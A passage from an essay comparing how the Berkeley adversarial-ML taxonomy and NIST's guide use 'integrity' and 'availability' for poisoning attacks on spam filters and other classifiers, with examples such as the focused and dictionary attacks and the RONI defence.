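The 2025 wording leaves some doubt about poisoning attacks that make a classifier inaccurate without slowing it down. Users still have timely access to the classifier, so such an attack counts as an availability breakdown only if "reliable" access includes accurate answers. In a set of talk slides, Vassilev defines availability more briefly as access to the model, and an integrity violation as anything that causes "incorrect model output". By these definitions, the attack on support vector machines would seem to violate integrity, although the guide lists it under availability.

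NIST's scheme distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker controls the labels, an important distinction that the Berkeley axes left out. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies data but somebody else labels it. The dictionary and focused attacks fit this description, since users mark the emails as spam. The 2012 attack doesn't, because the attacker picks the label. Barreno and colleagues discussed this limit on attackers in 2010 but did not give it an axis.

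### One attack with two labels

The old and new meanings can conflict, as in the earlier example of a contractor who uses the focused attack to hide a rival's bid from a customer.

This is an availability attack by the 2008 definition, because the filter has blocked a legitimate email. It is an integrity violation through targeted poisoning by the NIST definitions, because the contractor has made the filter misclassify one chosen email. The dictionary attack, which Nelson and colleagues presented in the same paper, is an availability attack under both.

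The change affects how to summarise the tests of RONI, the defence that rejects harmful training messages. RONI worked against the dictionary attack and mostly failed against the focused attack. Both were availability attacks in the older terms, but the focused attack is an integrity attack in the newer ones. A reader who doesn't know which meanings a summary uses could draw the wrong conclusion about what RONI protects.

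### Should researchers keep the two words?

The Berkeley group's version of the distinction helped researchers find new attacks. Earlier work had focused mostly on spammers who wanted their own messages delivered. The scheme treated the blocking of legitimate mail as a separate type of harm, which drew attention to attacks that spam filter research had largely neglected.

The distinction between false negatives and false positives also affects how defenders should test a system. Barreno and colleagues suggested in 2006 that defenders could detect poisoning by checking a newly trained system against a set of known intrusions and similar inputs. Such a test could show that the system had begun to miss intrusions, but defenders would also need a varied set of legitimate traffic to find out whether it had begun to block ordinary users.

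The direction of the error has mattered less in choosing a defence against poisoning. The regularisation and randomisation proposed in 2006 were the same for integrity and availability violations. How well RONI worked depended on whether an attack was broad or narrow. It struggled with the focused attack, which causes a false positive, and would probably also struggle with pseudospam, which causes false negatives.

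An advantage of the newer meaning is that it groups the focused attack with pseudospam, since both produce a few chosen errors and leave the rest of the system working. It also applies to digit classifiers and other systems with no malicious class. But it no longer indicates who was harmed. The focused attack hides a business's email from its customer, while pseudospam delivers unwanted advertisements.

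The Berkeley scheme used separate axes for which error an attack caused (violation) and how widely that error spread (specificity). Later writers have used "integrity" and "availability" mostly to describe how widely the error spreads, even though "targeted" and "indiscriminate" already described that more clearly.

The terms "integrity" and "availability" would be hard to drop, since they are now part of official terminology and a large literature. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by stating which error an attack causes and how widely. For example, "poisoning that makes a filter block one chosen email" describes the focused attack correctly under every definition since 2006, whereas "availability attack" is unclear without a date or definition.
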